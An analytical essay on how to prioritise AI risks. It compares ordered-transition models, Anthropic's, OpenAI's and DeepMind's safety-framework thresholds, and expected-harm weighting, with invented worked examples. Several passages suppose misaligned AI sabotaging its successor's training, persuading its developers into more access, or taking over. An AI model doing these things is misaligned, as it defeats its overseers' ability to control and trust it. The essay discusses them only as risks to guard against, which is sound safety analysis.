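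Toner also asks how intensively people can use each capability once it exists, which the date it crosses a threshold doesn't show. Some abilities are easy to multiply by 100,000, while others are hard to use even once. A company with one persuasive chatbot can run a million copies, but a system that gives excellent laboratory advice still needs someone to do each experiment. Two capabilities that crossed their thresholds on the same day could therefore cause very different amounts of harm a year later.

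Her most practical advice, which she added when she published the talk, is to push hard now on using AI for defence and safety. Because AI improves unevenly, it may lag in biodefence, computer security and alignment research, so people can't count on waiting for better systems and then applying them to this work. If AI lags in alignment research, Carlsmith's sweet spot may never arrive. Investing early can bring forward the date when AI can help.

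How much the money would help depends on how much of the work remains useful when the next model arrives. Data about past attacks, tests of whether a safety result is sound, and staff who know how to work with AI should remain useful, but software built around one model's weaknesses may not. Some defensive work also helps attackers, because a system that finds flaws for a hospital can find them for a thief. The money therefore does the most good where defenders are ready to fix the flaws the system finds.

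### Three trajectories and their priorities

The Forethought article on the silent intelligence explosion compares it with two other hypothetical paths and discusses what people should do today if they knew which one they were on. "Epistemics" here means how a society finds information, forms beliefs and makes decisions.

| Path | What changes first | The world in which AGI arrives | Priorities now |
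|---|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | little, until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement | much like today's, with familiar institutions | prepare to automate safety research; perhaps prepare a coordinated slowdown |
| Turbocharged economy | growth across many industries and faster research, with people still taking part | used to AI agents and new technology, but perhaps with high unemployment and new groups in power | technical and legal rules for AI agents; a healthy balance of power; governments that stay relevant and legitimate |
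| Epistemics first | how people find information, decide and coordinate | much better at understanding its situation, or misled by its own tools | groundwork for ambitious coordination; ways to measure which AI tools deserve trust |

The same project can be valuable on one path and nearly useless on another. A plan that relies on today's committees and ministries makes sense if AGI arrives suddenly, because these institutions will still exist. Forethought would give that plan low priority on the epistemics-first path, where better ways of deciding may have replaced these institutions. A very large negotiation in which AI systems help each party see its interests and check the others' promises could succeed on the epistemics-first path, but it would lack those essential tools on the silent path.

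Lizka, who wrote the article with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut, makes the case more bluntly in a companion post. Much discussion of AI risk assumes "present reality + AGI", in which AGI arrives in a world that earlier AI has barely changed. If that assumption is wrong, most preparation could turn out almost worthless. People might wish they had planned for enormous political will or for governments that could not cope, or had learned how to run large automated research projects.

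That probably overstates the loss. A reliable test for deceptive AI would be useful on all three paths, and so would protecting model weights from theft. The argument applies most strongly to work that depends on particular institutions, such as drafting rules for an agency that may lose its authority, and to plans that assume a certain level of public concern.

Forethought lists widespread access to dangerous knowledge, including biological weapons and cyber attacks, among the ways AI could first become important, but none of its three paths begins with a disaster of that kind. A major attack might lead to strict licensing of AI models, emergency powers for governments, or both, and the priorities would then differ from those in every row of the table. Forethought offers the paths as illustrations and assigns them no probabilities, so the omission is a gap in coverage more than an error.

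### Changing the order

Forethought argues that people may be able to choose the order of the transitions, at least partly, by investing more in some technologies than others and by speeding up or slowing down their adoption. Its main example is avoiding the silent path, which looks unusually dangerous because superintelligence would arrive before society had gained anything from earlier AI that might help to manage it. If that path is fairly likely but not inevitable, it could be worth speeding up AI that helps people to coordinate, or to automate safety work reliably, so that these tools exist before superintelligence arrives.

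*Cyborg Periods* had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier. It says that automating coordination faster than power would reduce existential risk, as would automating alignment research faster than AI research in general. If coordination and manufacturing advanced first, people might use narrow AI systems to bargain over how much power to give AI in politics and the economy, and a dominant coalition might become strong enough to enforce the agreement.

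A funder who wants to reverse the order in which two technologies arrive has to consider the gap between them and the side effects of speeding one up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automated research would arrive in month 20 and good coordination tools in month 25. A programme that brings the tools forward by six months puts them first, in month 19. But if the tools rely on better general-purpose models, work on those models could bring automated research forward too. If it did so by two months, research would arrive in month 18, still ahead of the tools, and everyone would have less time to prepare. The best candidates are therefore technologies that need little further progress in general AI but still lack things like usable software, trusted data and institutions willing to try them.

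Early epistemic tools could also do harm. A commenter on Lizka's post imagines an authoritarian government that gets them first and uses its superior strategic insight to make its power permanent. It wouldn't need to deceive the public or even reveal that it had the technology. Lizka agrees that the outcome depends partly on who has access and who adopts the tools. Another comment suggests that wider access could help, because it is often easier to check whether a proposal concentrates power than to devise one that doesn't. That advantage disappears if the people making the proposal can hide what they are doing. Putting coordination first is safer than putting superintelligence first only if a small group can't monopolise the tools, so funders have to pay for access and oversight as well as the technology.

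### Too many futures to plan for

Anyone who takes all of this seriously soon has more futures than a planner can use, whereas a stage model may be wrong but is simple enough for an official to remember. Toner herself says that the search space "explodes". Four thresholds can be crossed in 24 orders, not counting ties. If each of the four domains has a human period, then a cyborg period, then an AI period, there are eight transitions, which can occur in 2,520 orders. *Cyborg Periods* names six domains of central strategic importance, counting AI research and alignment research separately, which gives about 7.5 million orders.

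Evidence about particular pairs quickly reduces these numbers. If a planner is confident that cyber offence will arrive before both biology and automated research, only eight of the 24 orders remain. Forethought lists the kinds of evidence that could support such judgements: what each change requires technically, who is investing in it, how quickly people would adopt it, and whether one technology makes another likely. It thinks understanding the sequence would guide action at least as well as understanding AI timelines, which get far more attention. It is more confident that the question matters than in its tentative answers.

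Kulveit and Hadshar rely less on prediction because they think it unlikely that anyone can foresee the path accurately. They would rather become very good at correcting course. That works for quick responses, such as moving researchers between projects, but not for a vaccine factory that takes three years to build if the warning comes six months ahead. Slow responses require a forecast, even a poor one.

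The best reply to the objection is that a planner needs to track only the differences in order that would change a decision. If the choice about a particular grant or law depends only on whether persuasion arrives before automated research, the 24 orders fall into two groups of 12, and the planner can ignore the differences within each group. Three such comparisons produce at most eight groups, however many domains there are.

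### Persuasion first or research first

Suppose that a foundation can pay for one new team this year, and consider two invented orders.

In one scenario, AI becomes dangerously persuasive in month 12 and can automate AI research in month 36. During the two years between, voters, lawmakers and company boards can still decide how far to let that automation go, but persuasive AI systems can influence all of them. *Cyborg Periods* describes strange possible results, such as a new ideology that leads governments to nationalise AI companies or convinces people that handing power to AI is virtuous. The sensible first step is to protect the decision about automation from this influence. A team could measure how strongly the leading models shift opinions, press for rules that make AI systems identify themselves, and help officials consult the public in ways that automated campaigns can't flood.

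In the other order, automated research arrives in month 12 and dangerous persuasion in month 14. No legislature is likely to hold a full debate in those two months, and the companies will have begun automating research before mass persuasion can affect that decision. The first step is to prepare oversight inside the companies. The team could work out how to record what share of the research AI does, test whether one system is sabotaging the training of its successor, and get agreement in advance on which results would justify slowing down.

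The foundation doesn't know which order it will face, so it scores the benefit of each team out of ten.

| Team | Persuasion first | Research first |
|---|---|---|
| Protect public decisions | 6 | 1 |
| Prepare oversight of automated research | 3 | 8 |

If *p* is the probability that persuasion comes first, the expected benefit of protecting public decisions is 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 5*p*. For oversight it is 3*p* + 8(1 − *p*), or 8 − 5*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 70 percent, and oversight has the higher expected benefit below that. A forecaster who estimates *p* at 20 percent and one who estimates it at 60 percent should therefore both fund oversight. More forecasting is worth paying for only if it might raise the estimate above 70 percent.

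The 24 orders could shrink to two groups because this calculation leaves out biology and cyber offence, but the scores may not allow that much simplification. If cyber offence arrives before automated research, thieves may be able to steal a company's models and run them elsewhere, and oversight inside that company would then protect less. The foundation would have to split the research-first column by when cyber offence arrives, and split the other column too if its scores also changed. Splitting both would leave four cases to score, which is still manageable for one grant.

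## The case for a separate set of thresholds for each danger

Companies that build the most capable AI systems can't wait until people agree on the order of the transitions, because they have to make decisions about testing, security and release for every new model. Several companies make these decisions under published safety frameworks, which name the dangerous capabilities to test for and the safeguards each one requires. As a compromise, the frameworks keep the levels of a stage model but define them separately for each danger, so an AI system can be at a high level in cyber offence and a low one in biology.

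### How Anthropic took its levels apart

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The framework's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) originally described both models and the safeguards around them. One trigger for stronger safeguards was autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic has since revised the structure several times, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why.

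In October 2024 Anthropic redefined its levels as sets of safeguards, with separate capability thresholds to determine which set a model needed. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists two kinds of capability that required the third level, ASL-3: helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and doing research autonomously. Anthropic no longer thought that the degree of autonomous replication it had first considered called for ASL-3, so it made that ability a checkpoint that led to more testing.

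In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two, one for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher and one for AI that could dramatically speed up progress. It added a threshold for substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It also dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one. Bowman had wanted tests to be defined early in this way. Anthropic's policy had started with levels, but the company now explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This contradicts the version of the order assumption in which dangerous capabilities arrive together.

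A small change in May 2025 illustrates how much the dangers differ in the protection they need. Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Protection against insider theft would have done little about the company's main worries. For weapons, the main worry was large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, which requires no theft. For AI research, it was sabotage by the AI system itself.

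Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a complete rewrite, took effect in February 2026. Anthropic stopped assigning safety levels to future capabilities because it had found fixed lists of controls too rigid. Under the new version, developers should instead make a strong argument that their safeguards are good enough. Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the weapons thresholds, and dropped both the threshold for entry-level research and its unconditional commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and promises to delay its own work only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead. Anthropic argues that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

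The version of July 2026 has four thresholds:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** AI systems can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them.
- **Novel chemical and biological weapons.** AI systems can stand in for one of the few hundred or so specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely on AI systems so heavily, and give them so much access, that the systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
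- **Automated research in key domains.** AI systems can do or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development, energy, robotics and AI.

The misalignment threshold depends partly on how people use a system. A company could cross it by giving an existing model more access, without training a new one.

Anthropic's tests for automated research currently cover only AI research. It would consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute had been growing ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. In July 2026 Anthropic added that it would not count a case in which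 AI merely made up for a slowdown elsewhere. Under the speed test, a company short of chips could stay below the threshold even if its AI systems were as capable as those of a rival that had crossed it.

GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't honour, but it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The new version also does worse on Bowman's LeCun Test, because a sceptical manager can follow a list of controls, but judging whether an argument is strong requires some belief in the danger. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment, and would prefer third parties to decide.

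### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the dispute over persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each danger it tracks. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a model at the Critical level may open a new route to severe harm that has no ready precedent.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | helps people with basic training to create known threats | helps an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole engineering process without people |
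| Cyber offence | automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

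OpenAI can't release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has adequate safeguards. At Critical, it needs safeguards during development as well. In 2025 it had not yet worked out what those should be, so it promised to halt development at that level until it had. Cyber offence alone triggered this rule when OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains. By then the company was already replacing its 2025 Preparedness Framework, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* had reported in August 2026.

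The 2025 framework also changed the list of dangers. OpenAI split its former "model autonomy" category and kept only the self-improvement part as a tracked category. It moved long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and nuclear weapons to a list for further research. It removed persuasion from the framework, saying it would address it through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) found safety experts divided about the new version, with some praising its clearer risk categories. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

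Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which already had thresholds for biology, cyber offence and AI research. The three companies therefore cover different subsets of the same capabilities.

| Framework | Biology uplift | Cyber offence | Persuasion | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | two thresholds | none | none | one threshold |
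| OpenAI, April 2025 | High and Critical | High and Critical | none | High and Critical |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

OpenAI has since added persuasion back to its risk documents, though without a threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The other three have capability tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and suggests that monitoring a system after release may work better than testing the model beforehand. That argument is reasonable for influence campaigns, which depend heavily on who runs them and how many accounts they use. It would be weaker for a system that could talk its own developers into giving it more access, because the harm might happen before release.

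### What separate thresholds solve

When a model crosses the cyber threshold but not the biology one, a company with separate thresholds can strengthen its cyber safeguards and leave its biology safeguards unchanged. The company doesn't have to decide which stage it is in or forecast which capability will come next.

Separate thresholds also keep the number of rules small. Each of OpenAI's three tracked categories can be below High, at High or at Critical, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Planning for each combination separately would require 27 plans, but OpenAI needs only six rules, one for High and one for Critical in each category. This works only if the dangers are largely independent, because two capabilities may be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone.

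Separate thresholds also let each response fit the evidence. Sarma and colleagues recommend something similar in their RAND report, where governments base computer security measures on whether AI has shifted the balance between attackers and defenders, but can wait for changes in the labour market before acting on jobs. An official who follows this advice can act on either without first settling when AGI will arrive.

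The frameworks still contain something like a stage boundary. Anthropic calls for its strictest safeguards at the automated research threshold, because AI research alone could speed up progress so much that all the other threats develop very quickly. OpenAI gives a similar reason for tracking self-improvement. Both companies accept the stage modellers' claim that this transition affects all the other dangers, but they act on biological risks without waiting for it.

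Some safeguards aren't specific to one danger. Protecting a model's weights from theft helps against terrorists, criminals and hostile governments. In November 2026 OpenAI published a set of safeguards grouped by whether a model is in research, in use inside the company, or released. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes training without an internet connection and a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Measures like these are useful before anyone knows which threshold a model will cross first.

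### Which dangers get a threshold

If a framework sets no threshold for a danger, that danger triggers no action under the framework. If Anthropic built a model like Astra, the model's cyber skills alone would cross none of the company's four thresholds, although the company could still act under its other policies. Anthropic says it limits its framework to the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and deals with other concerns elsewhere.

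OpenAI has five criteria for tracking a capability. The capability must have a plausible path to severe harm, and it must be measurable. The harm must amount to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The danger must be new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't meet these criteria but doesn't say which ones it fails.

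Power concentration would also fit the same criteria poorly. A leader who used AI to take lasting control might kill few people and destroy little property, so the harm might never reach a limit expressed in deaths and dollars. No standard test measures how much a model would help with a coup, and the outcome would also depend on courts, soldiers and rival politicians. These are good reasons to doubt that a capability threshold would work for this danger, but they don't show that the danger is small. The criteria select risks that suit thresholds, so a planner who assumes the selected risks are the most important will neglect the ones that are hard to measure.

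Anthropic comes closer to covering power concentration. Its threshold for automated research refers to rapid disruptions of the global balance of power. Anthropic recommends that developers who reach this threshold have controls that stop even a chief executive from using internal models to cause a catastrophe. Such controls would make it harder for the head of an AI project to attempt the kind of coup that Forethought describes. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to meet alone, and it applies only once AI can automate research. A head of state might be able to fill government offices with loyal AI systems well before then.

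Dangers that nobody has thought of yet are missing as well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies with risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

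These scores measure companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do, and the scoring took some subjective judgement. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite. The gap between 18 and 54 percent is still informative. The novelty of the field can't explain it, because some company in the industry had already made each of the missing commitments.

### A High in one domain and a High in another

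The labels aren't comparable across domains. OpenAI's High means a significant increase in an existing danger, and it covers any harm above the minimum, whether five thousand people die or five million. The required safeguards also differ. At High in biology, OpenAI needs tight security and protection against misuse before it releases a model. At High in cyber offence, it also needs protection against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. At High in self-improvement, the framework requires only the security controls. The framework doesn't rank a model that is High in biology above or below one that is High in cyber offence.

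Comparing thresholds for different dangers would require estimating how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. Stelling and colleagues looked for limits stated in those terms, which they call risk tolerances, and every company scored below 25 percent. Many of the frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. Even combined, the companies' best practices reached only 39 percent on risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four areas, against 75 percent on governance. Companies therefore have much less to copy from one another on risk analysis than on governance.

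For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), researchers from Oxford, the OECD and GovAI, invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements in September and October 2024. The 166 who took part answered mostly on a five-point agreement scale, and a public consultation ran alongside. Participants generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold with different purposes, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that companies shouldn't set them alone. They were unsure how many tiers there should be and disagreed about how to justify any particular threshold.

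The agreement on several types of threshold gives the frameworks only indirect support. Schuett and colleagues use "types" to mean different kinds of measure, such as a model's abilities, the computing power used to train it, or the probability and severity of harm. A threshold based on probability and severity could in principle put biology and cyber offence on one scale, but participants also agreed that reliable ways to estimate those quantities are lacking. The survey didn't ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and Schuett and colleagues warn that their questions may have implied that they are. Some participants still raised doubts about whether thresholds are suitable.

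Anthropic now requires itself to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses each threat separately, then gives an overall assessment and explains why the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic prescribes no common unit or formula for weighing the threats and benefits, so the comparison depends on the judgement of the staff who write the report and the two executives who approve it. Readers can dispute the reasoning unless the company has redacted important parts of it.

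### Triggers and budgets

The best defence of the frameworks is that they are meant to trigger safeguards, not to rank risks. A building code can require fire exits and flood barriers without ranking the two disasters, because the owner has to install both. Similarly, under OpenAI's rules, if a model reaches High in two categories, the company has to meet both sets of requirements before release, whichever danger is greater.

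This works for a company that is able and willing to wait. When safeguards against two dangers require the same engineers, such a company delays the release and keeps its standards. Both the delay and the safeguards are a burden. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. Companies under pressure may also lower their standards. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk and that OpenAI's protections remain stronger than the rival's. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

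Governments and foundations usually can't wait, because they don't control the release. Suppose a company has published the weights of a model that is High in both biology and cyber offence, and a government agency has 60 specialists who could build defences (the numbers here are invented). Screening orders for synthetic DNA would take 120 specialist-weeks and repairing hospital software would take 180, so the agency would need five weeks to do both, whichever it did first.

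Let *b* be the expected weekly harm from biology without the screening, and *c* the expected weekly harm from cyber attacks without the repairs. If the agency starts with the screening, it finishes that after two weeks and the repairs after five, for a total expected harm of 2*b* + 5*c*. If it starts with the repairs, the total is 5*b* + 3*c*. The screening should therefore go first if *c* is less than 1.5*b*, and the repairs should go first if *c* is more. The agency can tell from the two High ratings that both jobs are worth doing, but not whether *c* is more or less than 1.5*b*.

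## The case for weighing risks by estimated harm

To choose between screening DNA orders and repairing hospital software, the agency has to estimate how much harm each job would prevent. A planner who always works this way doesn't need stages. The planner divides effort among all current dangers according to how much harm that effort would prevent, and adjusts the division whenever the estimates change.

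### Limits on risk and limits on ability

Older industries set limits on harm itself. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call such limits risk thresholds and ask whether AI companies could use them. For example, a company might decide not to release a system if doing so would raise the chance of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

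A capability threshold limits harm only indirectly, since an ability does damage only if somebody uses it and the defences fail. A risk threshold limits harm directly, which helps a company divide its safety staff consistently between biology and cyber offence. It also makes the company less able to decide, after a worrying test, that the result is acceptable. But reliable estimates of risk are still lacking, and Koessler and colleagues add that a company judged by its own estimates has a reason to produce low ones. Somebody also has to decide how much harm a system's benefits can justify.

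They therefore recommend a compromise. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which traces how an ability could lead to harm, and finds the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company tests its systems against it because abilities are easier to measure than risks. The risk estimates inform the threshold but don't determine it. If companies derived their thresholds for biology and cyber offence from the same limit, High would mean roughly the same danger in both domains.

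### What the estimates still lack

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to derive minimum thresholds that all AI companies could share. For misuse, they calculated the expected yearly harm from each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm each success causes. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 10 percent succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is then $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 12 percent, the expected harm rises to $180 million, so AI has added $80 million.

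Anterola and colleagues then adjust for how a company releases the model. Public access counts as 1, and access limited to vetted users counts as less than 1. Published weights can count as more than 1, because users can remove the safeguards.

Of the three dangers Anterola and colleagues study, cyber offence has the best data. By one estimate, cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. From that baseline, they calculate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. They used their own illustrative values for attack numbers, success rates and release factors, and they counted no benefit to defenders. About 73 percent of the added harm comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, where they think defenders already use AI well. Without that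 share, about $18 billion a year would remain.

The proposed cyber threshold does not depend on these dollar figures. A model crosses it by completing an entire 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network at least once, within a number of trials and a computing budget that the testers set beforehand.

They could not set a threshold for biology. A biological attack has to pass through several stages, from planning to delivery, and its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. If planning works half the time and the practical stages together work 2 percent of the time, the plot succeeds 1 percent of the time. A chatbot that made planning certain to succeed would raise that only to 2 percent, while one that raised the practical stages to 10 percent would raise it to 5 percent. Experts therefore need to estimate how much AI helps at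 each practical stage, which they have not yet done. Such estimates would also be hard to check, because there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times to compare them with, whereas a model of cyber risk can be compared with breach reports.

Anterola and colleagues don't model the harm from automated AI research because nothing like it has happened before. They instead propose a speed threshold, which a model crosses if it makes AI progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. Three months at five times the usual speed produces 1.25 years of progress, one year more than the trend. Anthropic's test, double the usual speed for a year, also gains one year. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds are therefore closer than they look, provided that both measure from the same trend and OpenAI's "several months" means three.

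This is a sensible trigger for safeguards, but a rate of progress doesn't measure harm, so a planner can't compare it with $68 billion of cybercrime. This method therefore can't assign a weight to the transition that matters most to stage modellers, and the planner has to judge how much weight to give it.

### From probabilities to weights

Dollars suit fraud, which a society can survive and pay for. For catastrophes from which there is no recovery, a better measure is the chance of avoiding all of them. Let *r*ᵢ be the probability that danger *i* causes such a catastrophe over some period. If the dangers are independent, the chance of surviving them all is

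S = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ).

Reducing one risk by an amount *d* raises S by *d* times the product of the other terms. The gain is smaller than *d* because preventing a pandemic saves the future only if nothing else destroys it. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Danger | Probability of catastrophe | Survival gained by removing one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 2% | 0.83 points |
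| Cyber offence | 3% | 0.84 points |
| AI takeover | 10% | 0.90 points |
| Power concentration | 5% | 0.86 points |

The chance of survival is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 81.3 percent. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point raises that chance by 0.01 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 0.90 points, while cutting biological risk by one point raises it by 0.83 points. Takeover is five times as likely as a biological catastrophe, but the gain from cutting its risk by a point is only 9 percent larger. If the same money could remove either 1.1 points of biological risk or one point of takeover risk, it would be better spent on biological risk.

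At these levels, how much a given effort can reduce a risk (its tractability) matters more than the size of the other risks. A risk's own size still limits how much it can be reduced, since no programme can cut a 2 percent risk by three percentage points.

The other risks matter much more when survival is unlikely. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) imagine two catastrophes, one that humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving and another that it has a 40 percent chance of surviving. Raising the 4 percent to 9 is better than raising the 40 percent to 80, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6 percent (9 percent of 40 percent) rather than 3.2 percent (4 percent of 80 percent).

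In their first experiment, 783 people divided an imaginary $100 million among three such risks. They spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. The survival chances in the experiment ranged from 1 to 99 percent, so neglecting them would do little harm at the levels in the table, but spreading money too evenly could do more. In Elga and colleagues' model, the last dollar does as much good as the first, and if $100 million could remove one point from any of the four risks, all of it should go to takeover. The main reason to divide a large budget is that real programmes run out of good projects.

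### Ord's portfolio

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) compares threats to humanity's long-term future and measures the importance of each by how much it contributes to the total risk. Where the risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, Ord would divide resources in proportion to those contributions. With the invented figures, takeover would get about 50 percent of the budget, power concentration 25, cyber offence 15 and biology 10.

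*A critique of The Precipice*, which four participants in a training exercise wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Ord never justifies this rule and that its apparent source offers it only as a conjecture. The rule does follow from a plausible assumption about diminishing returns, that each doubling of spending on any risk removes the same fraction of it. The good done by the next dollar is then proportional to the size of the risk divided by current spending on it. With a budget of $100 million, Ord's division makes that ratio the same for all four risks: 10/50, 5/25, 3/15 and 2/10 are all 0.2. Moving a dollar from one risk to another would therefore gain nothing, apart from the small differences in the last column of the table.

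The four critics mainly object that Ord hardly tries to estimate tractability. They argue that biological risk is fairly well understood and that much of the remaining work is engineering and regulation, while nobody has a precise account of how a disaster with misaligned AI would unfold. If work on biological risk were three times as tractable as work on the other risks, its share would rise from 10 to 25 percent, and AI takeover's share would fall from 50 to about 42 percent.

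Ord's proportions are for the whole world's spending, and he advises each funder to move that spending closer to them. Suppose others already spend $30 million on takeover, $5 million on power concentration, $40 million on cyber offence and $25 million on biology. A foundation with another $20 million should give nothing to cyber offence or biology. Under the same assumption about returns, it should give about $13 million to power concentration and $7 million to takeover, even though takeover is the larger risk.

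The argument so far assumes that the catastrophes are equally bad. *Total existential risk*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends that assumption for most existential catastrophes because they destroy nearly all of humanity's potential. The assumption fails if an outcome would be much worse than extinction. Total risk can also be a misleading measure of a technology that has great benefits as well as dangers, and the entry gives AI as an example.

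The assumption is less reliable for the four dangers here, since humanity could recover from most pandemics and cyber attacks. If a planner expects a typical AI-assisted pandemic to do a tenth of the harm of a permanent takeover, cutting the risk of such a pandemic by one point prevents about as much expected harm as cutting the risk of takeover by a tenth of a point. That judgement changes the weights far more than the difference between 0.83 and 0.90 does.

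### Dangers that occur together

Suppose the only dangers are a biological catastrophe, with a 2 percent chance, and an AI takeover, with a 10 percent chance. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 11.8 percent, and eliminating the biological danger lowers it by 1.8 points. If a biological catastrophe happens only when a takeover also happens, the chance of at least one is 10 percent, and eliminating the biological danger does not lower it. If the two can never happen together, the chance of at least one is 12 percent, and eliminating the biological danger lowers it by the full 2 points.

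AI dangers are likely to share causes. In a hypothetical case, there is an even chance of a reckless race between companies. The risk of takeover is 18 percent with a race and 2 percent without one, and the risk of power concentration is 9 percent with a race and 1 percent without one. The averages are 10 and 5 percent, as in the table, and the chance of avoiding both dangers is 85.8 percent. Eliminating only the takeover risk would raise that chance to 95 percent, but preventing the race would raise it to 97 percent. A planner who lists only the four dangers could miss the best investment, because the race isn't one of them. Ord accounts for such causes by including risk factors, which make catastrophe more likely without being catastrophes themselves.

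Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current risk models assume their inputs are independent, usually without justification. Estimating the correlations instead is laborious, because five inputs have ten pairs that might be correlated and ten inputs have 45, with little evidence about any of them.

Correlation also matters within a single attack. Jackson and colleagues expect a system that is good at writing malware to be good at evading detection too. An attack that needs two steps, each of which works half the time, succeeds 25 percent of the time if the steps are independent and 50 percent of the time if they always work or fail together. Ignoring a shared cause overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe but understates the chance that a multi-step attack succeeds, and these errors won't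 necessarily cancel out.

### Why averaging two stage plans fails

A planner who can't tell which stage the world is in might try to keep the stage model by averaging the plans for each stage. In the invented plan from the opening section, cyber offence and biology each get 10 percent of the effort before AI reaches a certain level of ability and 30 percent after. If both stages seem equally likely, the average is 20 percent for each risk.

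Suppose that AI has crossed the cyber threshold but not the biology one. Cyber offence should then get a larger share than biology, but averaging the two plans always gives them equal shares, because each gets 10 + 20*w* percent if the planner puts a probability *w* on the later stage. Better evidence about which stage the world is in would not help, because it is in neither.

Averaging works if the planner does it separately for each danger, rather than using one probability for both as the stage model requires. If there is a 90 percent chance that AI has crossed the cyber threshold and a 20 percent chance that it has crossed the biology threshold, cyber offence gets 10 + 20 × 0.9 = 28 percent and biology gets 10 + 20 × 0.2 = 14 percent.

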